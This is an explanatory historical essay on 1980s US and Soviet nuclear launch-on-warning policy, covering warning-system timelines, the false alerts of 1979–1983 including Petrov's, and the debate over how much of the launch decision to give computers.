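# Two-key and human-supervisor designs for computer-assisted nuclear launch decisions, and the 1980s debate over keeping a person in the loop

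## How a missile warning became a launch decision around 1980

In a two-key design for nuclear launch, a computer and a human operator must both identify an attack as real before any missile can be launched. A human-supervisor design adds a supervisor who decides when the computer and the operator disagree. Both designs were part of a 1980s debate over how much of the decision to retaliate people could hand to machines, and whether a person with minutes to check a computer's warning was really checking it. The debate centred on the United States and the Soviet Union, which each kept long-range nuclear missiles ready to fire at the other and ran a network of satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack.

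### Why missiles in silos set a deadline

American planners spread their long-range nuclear weapons across bombers, submarines and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Bombers could take off at the first warning and turn back later. Submarines stayed hidden at sea. The ICBMs stood in hardened underground silos that could not move, so an attacker who knew where they were needed only a missile accurate enough to hit them. Missile accuracy had improved fast. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) lists a typical miss of 1,300 metres for the older American Titan II and 280 metres for the Minuteman III, and Soviet figures that fell from 1,400 metres to 350.

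A president warned of incoming missiles could wait and retaliate with whatever survived, which strategists called riding out the attack. Or he could fire the ICBMs while the enemy's warheads were still in flight, so that they hit empty silos. ICBMs, unlike bombers, could not be recalled after launch, but waiting risked losing them in their silos. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, summed up this pressure to launch as "use 'em or lose 'em".

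A first strike on the silos was never certain to work, as Borning pointed out, and the submarines would have survived one. But American doctrine required bombers, submarines and ICBMs each to be capable of retaliation, so planners treated the silos' vulnerability as a problem they had to solve. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land, so it had more to lose from such a strike.

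Launch on warning means firing missiles in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. The Pentagon usually used the term "launch under attack" instead, which writers defined differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Other writers reserved "launch under attack" for a launch based on stronger evidence. Borning noted that some of them meant reports of actual explosions, while others meant agreement between redundant sensors.

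*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a master's thesis by Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh at the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguished launch on warning from launch under attack by the quality of the evidence. Marsh defined launch on warning as firing some of the threatened ICBMs on the basis of one kind of sensor and a low-confidence assessment. Launch under attack required two kinds of sensor and high confidence. When an official of the period said that the United States did not practise launch on warning, his meaning therefore depended heavily on how he defined the term.

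### From the satellite to the missile crew

Satellites gave the first warning, using infrared sensors that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. In Marsh's account, a report of a possible launch came within about 30 seconds. Over the next minute and a half, the system added a probable launch point and a direction. Computers at a ground station analysed the signal, passed the result to an operator and sent a message to the command posts.

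The second warning came from radar. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England covered the polar route that Soviet ICBMs would take, and others on the American coasts scanned for missiles launched from submarines. The military called this combination of satellites and radar "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so a single natural oddity is unlikely to trigger both.

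The reports came together at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warning of missile attack on North America, in its headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also followed the warning from its command post, as did staff at the Pentagon's command center and its underground alternate in Maryland, but only NORAD had all the information. Its staff called the sensor site to ask whether people there saw the same thing. Specialists checked whether the object was one of the 4,000 or so already in orbit, whether solar activity could explain the signal, and whether intelligence officers knew of a scheduled Soviet test. NORAD's commander then gave his assessment, with high or low confidence.

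While this went on, officers conferred at up to three levels.

The lowest-level conference was the missile display conference, which any of the four duty officers could call. If the sensor site had nothing on its own display, NORAD looked for the fault and took the warning no further. If the site agreed with NORAD, the commander escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They could order first steps to protect the forces, such as getting bombers ready to take off. The highest level was the missile attack conference, which included the president and all the senior people. Marsh wrote in one place that it followed a high-confidence assessment, though in her timing model the president could also hear a low-confidence one.

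Each more serious level of conference was called far less often, according to NORAD figures that Marsh reproduced. From 1977 to 1983 there were 17,796 routine conferences, 999 display conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. All six took place between 1978 and 1980, the years of the best-known false alerts. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. Display conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which alarmed some outside analysts. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet test launches and a change in the criteria for calling a conference.

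If the president decided to fire, his order went out as an Emergency Action Message, which Carter described as short, preformatted and encrypted. Missile crews had to decode it, check that it was genuine, unlock the system and launch, under a two-person rule that required two authorized people to act together.

People were involved all along the chain, and Marsh used this to argue that depending on computers did not mean being controlled by them. Some writers had modelled the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one interlocked machine, in which a false alarm at one end would set off a war at the other. Marsh replied that the computers that processed warning data had no control over the launch procedure, which ran on a separate computer system.

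At the time, this was called having a "man in the loop". In the strict sense, a person is in the loop if the action cannot happen without their approval. Marsh used the phrase more loosely, for anyone who observed and evaluated the data at any stage. A radar operator who reports seeing nothing may well stop a false alarm, and most false alarms end that way, but the operator has no veto over the launch, as the president does.

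### How many minutes were left

Carter put the flight time of a land-based ICBM at 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched missile at 10. Borning also gave about 30 minutes for the ICBM. Marsh gave 25 to 30 minutes for the ICBM and 9 to 12 for the submarine-launched missile, but said that a missile fired from close to the coast might take as little as 4.

To find out how much of this time the president would get, Marsh drew a timeline of the launch, the first detection, the computer's classification of it as a threat or not, the second detection by a different kind of sensor, NORAD's assessment, the last moment at which an order could still work, and the impact. Nobody had timings from a real attack, so she gave each interval a length she thought reasonable and subtracted to find the time left for the president. She assumed that the sensors picked up the missiles promptly, that communications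 held until impact and that the computers worked, and she left out sabotage and human error in communications. These choices make her estimate of the president's time generous.

| Minutes after enemy launch | ICBM (30-minute flight) | Submarine missile (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report complete | 2 | 2 |
| Computer labels it threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
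| NORAD states its confidence | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last useful moment for an order, if launch takes 3 minutes | 27 | 9 |
| **Minutes left for the president** | **17 to 21** | **0 to 3** |
| Minutes left if launch takes 6 minutes | 14 to 18 | 0 |

The last row reflects Marsh's doubts about the three-minute figure, which covered encoding, decoding, checking and firing, as in an exercise. She thought six minutes was more realistic for crews who would be coping with shock, confusion and denial on receiving a real order.

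She then recalculated the timeline with the conferences included. They added little delay for an ICBM, because officers could confer while they waited for the radar. If each conference took about a minute, the president had 20.5 minutes at best, or 17.5 if NORAD waited for a slow radar confirmation. When she allowed six minutes for the launch, she gave 17.5 and 13.5 minutes, though by her own numbers the second figure should be 14.5. For a submarine missile, he had 2.5 minutes at best and none at worst, even if each conference took only half a minute.

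Marsh's estimate that radar would confirm an ICBM within 10 minutes of launch seems optimistic. Borning wrote that the northern radars could detect one "within 15 minutes", about halfway through its flight. This fits the National Security Archive's account that the same radar system gave 15 minutes' warning when it entered service in the early 1960s. If confirmation takes 15 minutes, Marsh's time line leaves the president 11.5 minutes, or 8.5 if the launch takes six minutes. That is still enough time for a conversation, but about half of what she allowed.

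Her launch times are better supported. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas had earlier reported that crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out a launch order. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told the National Security Archive that that figure was out of date by his time and that a launch took three minutes at most. A 1975 study at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, put the missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

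The bigger problem was that submarine missiles could hit Washington, NORAD and the Strategic Air Command while the ICBMs were still on their way, making the president's 17 minutes useless. A mid-1981 Pentagon report considered such an attack with American forces already on high alert. It estimated that 3.5 minutes would pass between the first submarine missile breaking the water and the attacks on command and communications. The United States would have to assess the attack, decide how to respond and transmit the order in that time, and the report concluded that no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough.

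### What a second sensor bought

The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false launch is a response to an attack that is not happening, and a missed launch is a failure to launch in time when the attack is real. Marsh described these as the two error types of a statistical test and observed that, for a given warning, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. For example, waiting for the radar makes a false launch less likely, but it takes 3 to 7 minutes, which makes a missed launch more likely.

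She tried to estimate the benefit. There had been six threat assessment conferences in six years, or about one false alarm a year. She reasoned that if the president were willing to launch based on one kind of sensor and a low-confidence assessment, a false launch could happen as soon as one of those alarms lasted long enough to convince him. The expected time until a false launch might therefore be as short as a year.

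If he insisted on two kinds of sensor, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to launch. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive independently and at random, at a rate λ of one a year. The chance that the next one comes within *k* minutes of the last is then

P = 1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk.

For an ICBM, *k* is 27 minutes, the 30-minute flight minus the three-minute overlap. A year has 525,600 minutes, so P is about 0.000051, and with one alarm a year the expected wait is about 19,467 years. For a submarine missile, *k* is 9 minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. Marsh thought the real waits would be longer, because she had counted any two alarms as a pair, including two from the same kind of sensor. She concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident under such a rule.

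It is hard to put much weight on either end of this range. By Marsh's own account, the people at the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. The false alarms therefore did not come from the sensors, and their rate is a poor guide to how often a satellite or radar will err. Nor would they have led to a launch under her own definition of launch on warning, which requires the site to confirm the threat. Her calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, but a fault in equipment that handles both sensors' reports could put a matching false attack on the screen from each.

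The ranking of the two policies is much more reliable than the numbers. A second sensor of a different kind makes a false launch less likely. A president had time to wait for its confirmation under an ICBM attack, but under a submarine missile attack the wait could leave him no time to decide.

### The option and the reliance on it

The United States could launch on warning well before its governments would say whether they intended to. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that officials argued about launching on warning for two decades. By one witness's account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told an Air Force general in the early 1960s that the country would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office. In 1968, Strategic Air Command planners judged "fire on warning" the best military response to one kind of submarine attack, but politically unacceptable. A 1978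 Pentagon study apparently treated the capability as already in place but objected to depending on it. The study accepted that a president was able to make the decision within minutes, but argued that policy should not force him to.

The option to launch on warning entered the nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979, at first for Minuteman missiles only. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, wanted it removed because he thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. His memo seems to have gone no further than his boss. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter's Presidential Directive 59 stated that launch on warning was not the policy, but that pre-planned options for it were to be available. Later governments largely kept this position.

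Ronald Reagan replaced that directive in October 1981 with National Security Decision Directive 13, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. The new directive kept the American policy "not to rely on launching our nuclear forces in an irrevocable manner" on warning of a Soviet missile attack. It also required the United States to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it might respond to such a warning. Bombers, which could be recalled, had to be ready to take off immediately.

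Saying that the government did not rely on a launch did not forbid one, and Reagan left the option in the war plan. The public could not assess the wording because the directive was top secret. An early partial release of the White House text does not contain the sentence, and an appeals panel released the full version only decades later. Reagan's directive stood until 1997, when Bill Clinton signed the first full rewrite of it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton Orders Revised Nuclear Weapon Policy* (1997).

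Officials' public statements were consistent with this. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress, in testimony that Borning quoted, that launch on warning was an option the United States had and must maintain, because the enemy could not rule out its use. In May 1983 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators that new missiles in old silos would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". They declined to say whether the country was moving towards launch under attack.

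Blair, who by then had also worked at the Defense Department, told Congress that declared doctrine was a poor guide to how the forces operated. He said they were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because commanders had little confidence that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. His claim and the directive can both be true. A president may sincerely intend not to rely on a quick launch and still find in a crisis that, given the command system, he cannot count on any other kind. The Pentagon's 1981 finding about the 3.5 minutes makes it doubtful that he could have counted on a quick launch either.

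Much less is known about the Soviet side. Defense minister Dmitri Ustinov denied in March 1983 that his country was adopting launch on warning. The Pentagon reported that Soviet crews practised launching under tight time limits, and that the Soviet Union had built satellites and radars that could give its leaders time to launch before incoming missiles struck. American Pershing II missiles, soon to be deployed in Western Europe, would cut into that time because they could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less.

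## False warnings and how people recognized them

A country that planned to launch on warning had to trust its warning system, but between 1979 and 1983 both the American and Soviet systems reported attacks that were not happening. Some alarms came from false data, with computers displaying missiles that the sensors had not detected. Others began with a real object or flash of light that the system misidentified as an attack. In an earlier false alarm, in 1960, a radar worked as designed but detected the rising moon, which its designers had not considered.

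### How often it happened

After two false alerts in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers called these when a sensor picked up something that was plainly no threat, or when staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, the level that brought in senior officers.

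Sources give the number of display conferences as either 3,703 or 147, and the number of threat assessment conferences as either four or five. Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, gave 147 and five. His 147 leaves out the routine conferences. Both he and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, reached five by counting the alert of 6 June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, treats this as a mistake, and the best evidence supports that view. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a staff memo from the day of the alert, reported that officers had kept it below the level of a threat assessment conference, so the correct figure is four. Marsh's six covered a longer period, so two of hers must fall outside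 these 18 months.

None of these figures measures how often the computers themselves failed. According to Hart and Goldwater, all 3,703 routine conferences began with a sensor. NORAD's spokesmen thought a computer or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

### False data: the exercise of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. A declassified memo released by the National Security Archive describes more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display, while a later summary by the Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The attack looked realistic because it came from an exercise. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the attack as the one American planners feared most, a strike on both the command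 system and the nuclear forces.

Officers looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, and neither showed any missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data was transmitted for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism to the fairly calm relations with Moscow at the time.

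By then ten fighters were in the air, as was the aircraft from which the president was to command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on the missile crews. Forden writes that they received a preliminary warning. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, wrote that all ICBM bases went on a low-level alert, which involved taking launch keys out of their strongboxes and putting them in their slots. According to the declassified memo, nobody ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Forden's account could be consistent with the memo if the crews received a warning without an order to act on it, but Schaefer's is hard to reconcile with the memo.

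Pentagon officials told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that explanation a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live warning display. After a four-month inquiry, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was "human error computer error or a combination of both". Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

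NORAD responded by building a separate test centre so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live system. This removed one source of false data, but the next false warning came from a different source.

### False data: the failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the machine that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

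The fault first caused a false warning on 28 May. For six seconds, displays showed 2,020 missiles at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and 9,000 at the Pentagon's alternate command center. Nobody acted on the warning, though NORAD began looking for the fault. On 3 June the problem returned for half an hour. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described that night to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The timeline below combines his memo with Hart and Goldwater's report and the 2023 reconstruction, which disagree on some details.

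| Minutes after first false display | On the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 to 4 | SAC's screen cleared | NORAD reported all clear; crews stopped engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
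| 14 | Pentagon: soon afterwards, 220 ICBMs, all shown as having already hit | Pentagon duty officer called a display conference |
| 15 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 24 | | Duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 29 | | NORAD formally reported no attack |
| 32 to 33 | | Conference ended, then SAC's alert |

Borning's account, in which officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, fits only the first phase at SAC.

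Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that people at all the command posts had recognized the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers jumped about in a way that they would not in a real attack, and the attack shown differed between command posts. Checking the sensors was easy because all four command posts received data directly from the satellites and the coastal radars, along with NORAD's analysis. SAC had no direct feed from the northern radars, so when its screen showed 2,020 ICBMs, staff there could not check the number against those radars and depended on NORAD.

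NORAD could help because its own screen received the data by another route and never showed the false missiles, although it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. An officer at SAC who phoned NORAD was therefore checking the warning with someone whose screen did not share the fault. In November, the simulated attack had also appeared on NORAD's screen, so the same phone call would have confirmed the false warning.

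The officers took far longer to end the alert than to decide it was false. NORAD judged the data false at minute 15, but nine minutes later the duty officer at the Pentagon escalated to a more serious conference. Hart and Goldwater accepted that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this "way too generous", because escalating set off further precautions, including the take-off in the Pacific. It blames the checklists, which gave officers no way to declare that they did not trust the display. Hart and Goldwater thought the system had worked, because people had judged correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. They were right that the United States was not close to launching, but the procedures ran for another quarter of an hour after the officers had judged the warning false, and a real submarine attack would have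 been over by then.

On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was running the same configuration to try to reproduce it. Displays showed 2,000 ICBMs at SAC, six missiles at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the alternate center. SAC started its aircraft engines again, although its staff had dealt with a false alarm three days earlier. The others were quicker this time. They called a display conference after two minutes, NORAD reported no attack a minute and a half later, and they closed the conference after four. SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes, until three minutes after the false numbers stopped.

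Brown told a surprised President Carter that engineers could not get the 46-cent chip to fail again in tests, but their later analysis still identified it as the cause. Stray 2s also do not explain the six missiles on 6 June or the 9,000 on 28 May, according to the 2023 reconstruction. Whatever the full explanation, NORAD's test messages resembled attack warnings, so a small fault could look like an attack. NORAD changed the messages to remove the resemblance, added error checking, and installed a display of what it was transmitting. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first.

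A famous story about the false alert of November 1979 may actually describe the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which was the cause of the November alert. But Forden puts that alert shortly before 9 a.m., while the alert of 3 June began before 2:30 a.m. in Washington, with 200 and then 2,020 missiles on the screens. Odom monitored the conference call that night. If the call to Brzezinski happened as Gates described, it fits June better.

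### Real signals misread

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The system reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off the coast and predicted a point of impact. The Pentagon phoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Officers held a threat assessment conference before they established that the alarm was false.

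The alarm of March 1980 began with four real missiles, launched during a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. According to a 1980 background note for officials, released by the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union made 50 to 60 test launches a year, and duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless. But for one of these four, the computer's projection of where it might land, known as the threat fan, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that this track led NORAD and the Pentagon to call a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m.

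These two conferences contradict Marsh's claim that the people at the sensor sites saw no sign of a launch in any of the six she counted. In one, a radar reported a launch, and in the other, a launch really happened. Half the threat assessment conferences in Hart and Goldwater's count therefore began with something a sensor had detected. Checking the sensor data again would not settle such a case, so somebody had to work out what the object was or wait to see where it went. Schaefer gives an earlier example from 1973, when a computer predicted that a Soviet test missile headed for Siberia would land in California, and an alert went out to American missile and bomber bases.

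The best-known false warning occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new satellite network. The screen showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

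*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflected from high clouds caused the false warning, but describes this as a guess based on analysis. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, partly so that the atmosphere would absorb sunlight reflected from the ground and clouds. That night, close to the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds over the field probably acted as mirrors and sent bright infrared light straight into the sensor, above most of the air that would have absorbed it. The system counted more launches as different clouds caught the sun. The Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the following year to view the same fields from a different angle, which fits this explanation.

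Petrov doubted the alert partly because he believed that an American attack would be massive, and "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checking so smoothly that he was suspicious. A separate group of operators watching for missiles told him they had seen none, though his instructions were to decide on the basis of the computer. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He told the BBC that he then waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right. Looking back, he put the odds that he was right at 50-50.

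The system probably sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov then told his superiors he judged it false, rather than keeping it from them as in the popular version. He could not have launched anything himself, and it is uncertain what the leadership would have done if he had confirmed the alert. He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, but that number depended on how sunlight reflected off clouds. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, Soviet leaders might have launched by mistake. Judged by the number of missiles, the exercise data of November 1979 would easily have looked like a real attack.

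Checking a warning against a different kind of sensor is a better safeguard than judging it by the size of the apparent attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile sent to blind their radars, and Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that linked him to his military advisers. Forden argues that Russia's early-warning satellites must have shown Yeltsin that no mass launch from the American missile fields was under way.

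### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The system rated the warning 99.9 percent certain, according to Borning. The radar's signals had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway, and the system misidentified the echoes as missiles.

The gap in the design at Thule was different from the one in the Soviet satellites, though both cases could count as misread signals. The Soviet designers knew that reflected sunlight could fool a sensor and chose an angle to prevent it. Borning wrote that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the Thule system should act, so it had no safeguard against that error.

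The alarm put NORAD on its maximum alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Staff quickly realized that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive. The 99.9 percent figure didn't help them, because it could account only for possibilities the designers had allowed for. Programmers later gave this case a lot of attention.

### Why a crisis makes a warning harder to dismiss

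The officers who dismissed these warnings had evidence from the sensors, but they also believed from the start that a Soviet attack on an ordinary night was very unlikely. A simple calculation shows how much that belief mattered.

Suppose that a real attack always leads to a threat assessment conference. Suppose also that about five such conferences happen in 547 days without an attack, which is the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied, with 6 June included as a near miss. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is then about 0.009 a day. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that a conference means a real attack is

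P = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Nobody knows *p*, so these two values are invented. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 in calm times, 100,000 such days would bring one real attack and about 900 false alarms, and about 0.1% of conferences would be for a real attack. If *p* is 1 in 100 in a severe crisis, 10,000 such days would bring 100 attacks and about 90 false alarms, and about 52% of conferences would be for a real attack. With four conferences instead of five, the results are 0.14% and 58%.

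The system is equally reliable in calm times and in the crisis, and the screens might show the same thing. An officer who assumes the alarm is false will nearly always be right in calm times but wrong about half the time in the crisis. A good record of dismissing false alarms in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that officers could safely do the same in a crisis.

Checking the sensors helps in both cases. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the sensors would miss one real attack in 100. If officers look and find nothing, the 52% chance of a real attack falls to about 1%. Officers could have caught the false data of 1979 and 1980 this way even in a crisis, provided they had time to look and believed what they saw. This check would not have helped Petrov in the same way, because the error came from his sensor.

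Borning expected officers in a crisis to be less ready to blame the computer, and he described a night when several errors coincided. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Together, the reports looked like preparations for war, and one general reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a single massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

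Operators can also become too ready to dismiss warnings. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 incident that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Brown told President Carter he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from leading people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had identified the June data as false, and asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy who could feed false missile data into the system might lead its operators to ignore a real attack.

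The precautions could also make a crisis worse. On 3 June, about 100 B-52 crews started their engines, and Soviet intelligence may have seen some of this. Pentagon officials reported no rise in Soviet readiness that night. But in a crisis, Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing to take off would have had good reason to take their own warnings more seriously, and their response could then have alarmed the Americans. When reporters asked Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross about this danger, he said he was "going to duck that question."

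## What a computer could add to the decision, and why programmers distrusted it

The officers who dismissed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 needed several minutes, and a submarine missile attack might have left them less time than that. One way to save time was to give computers more of the work. Computers already turned sensor data into a display of incoming missiles. They could also be used to judge whether the attack was real and, at the extreme, to fire the ICBMs without human approval. Schaefer, a peace campaigner, used "launch on warning" more narrowly than usual, for a system close to that extreme in which machines decided and the president could at most answer yes or no.

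### Saving time

Supporters of automation thought people could no longer keep up with the data. Borning quotes a defence-industry manager who wrote that "manual methods" of merging reports from different sources were "no longer adequate", so computers would have to combine them automatically. Campbell similarly thought that, in carrying out a nuclear attack or defence, "only computers can control the volume of information" and keep events in the right order in the minutes available.

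But processing was already a small part of the delay. In Marsh's timeline, the computer took half a minute to label the satellite report as a threat or no threat. The rest of the time was spent waiting for the radar, deciding, and sending and carrying out the order. A faster computer would have saved only seconds. A system that fired on the computer's reading of the satellite data alone could have acted two and a half minutes after a submarine launched its missile, with 6.5 minutes to spare. A president who waited for the radar and for NORAD's assessment had three minutes at most. Almost all of the time saved would therefore have come from dropping the radar check and the human decision.

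Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, objected to taking the decision away from people. Writing in 1969, he accepted that launch on warning was "technically viable", according to Schaefer, but thought it would leave the choice to a "preprogrammed President". He called it "morally and politically unacceptable" to make so terrible a decision at such short notice. He worried about false alarms, but also about how the system would respond to a small or accidental Soviet launch. The warning would then be correct, so a more accurate computer would be more likely to start a war.

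William Perry, recently retired as the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, was enthusiastic about military electronics, but he said he could not discuss launch on warning "without breaking into tears" because it amounted to "turning over the decision to start World War III". Schaefer thought this sounded a bit ludicrous from a man who supported expensive new missiles to protect the same silos. She suspected the electronics he promoted might one day make such a system possible.

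Giving the president a yes-or-no choice does not fully answer York's objection. According to a 1978 Pentagon study in the National Security Archive's documents, the president and his possible successors would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, the system would have to pass his authority quickly to a properly briefed survivor. The science writer Nigel Calder thought a president might refuse to act until warheads began exploding, however strong the electronic evidence. Schaefer thought this hesitation wise but pointed out that it would defeat the purpose of launching on warning. A designer who wants to guarantee a launch in time therefore has a reason to take the choice away from the president, which York found unacceptable.

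Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wanted to remove the need for a quick decision. According to Borning, he proposed a long-term goal of withholding authority for any offensive U.S. nuclear operation until 24 hours after a Soviet attack. Submarines could wait that long, but too little of the command system might survive for anyone to give the order.

### Deterring an attack on the silos

Supporters of launch on warning hoped that the ability to do it would deter an attack, so that it would never have to happen. If the American missiles had launched before the Soviet warheads arrived, the Soviets would have used up their own missiles on empty silos and still suffered the retaliation. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, several years before he became defense secretary. He thought that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively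 risky and unattractive" proposition. Frank Perez, an intelligence official at the State Department, added that the Soviets would be able to see that the United States had this ability, though he said he was not advocating it.

It was also cheap, which von Hippel considers its main advantage in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (2024). The Pentagon's other plan was to hide 200 large new MX missiles by driving them between 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads. Nevada and Utah, where the roads would have been built, rejected it.

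Deterrence is a good argument for having the option to launch quickly, but a weaker one for letting a computer exercise it. A 1975 RAND study recommended developing the technical ability to launch quickly so that "no adversary would dare assume" that the United States could not do it. The study advised against declaring such a policy, and concluded that saving the ICBMs was not important enough to require so dangerous a commitment. Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials also wanted to keep Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the United States appearing irrational.

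An automatic system would replace this uncertainty with a near guarantee, but it would also respond to any false alarm it classified as an attack. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a guarantee would deter an attacker who already fears a quick launch. Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, noted that even a perfect strike on the silos would destroy less than a third of the American strategic force, which is a reason to think the guarantee would add little.

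Officials saw other drawbacks in the policy. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst in Nixon's White House, worried that it might push one side into acting too soon in a crisis. A 1979 RAND report objected that the policy would "give the Soviets control over when our ICBM force was used".

In a memo of the same year, William Odom called the warning system too poor to rely on and also criticized the choice of targets. The option in the war plan aimed the missiles at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets. Odom thought this could still provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind them. His point about the silos considerably weakens the deterrence argument, because a Soviet leader who had already fired his missiles would lose little if the retaliation hit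 their empty silos.

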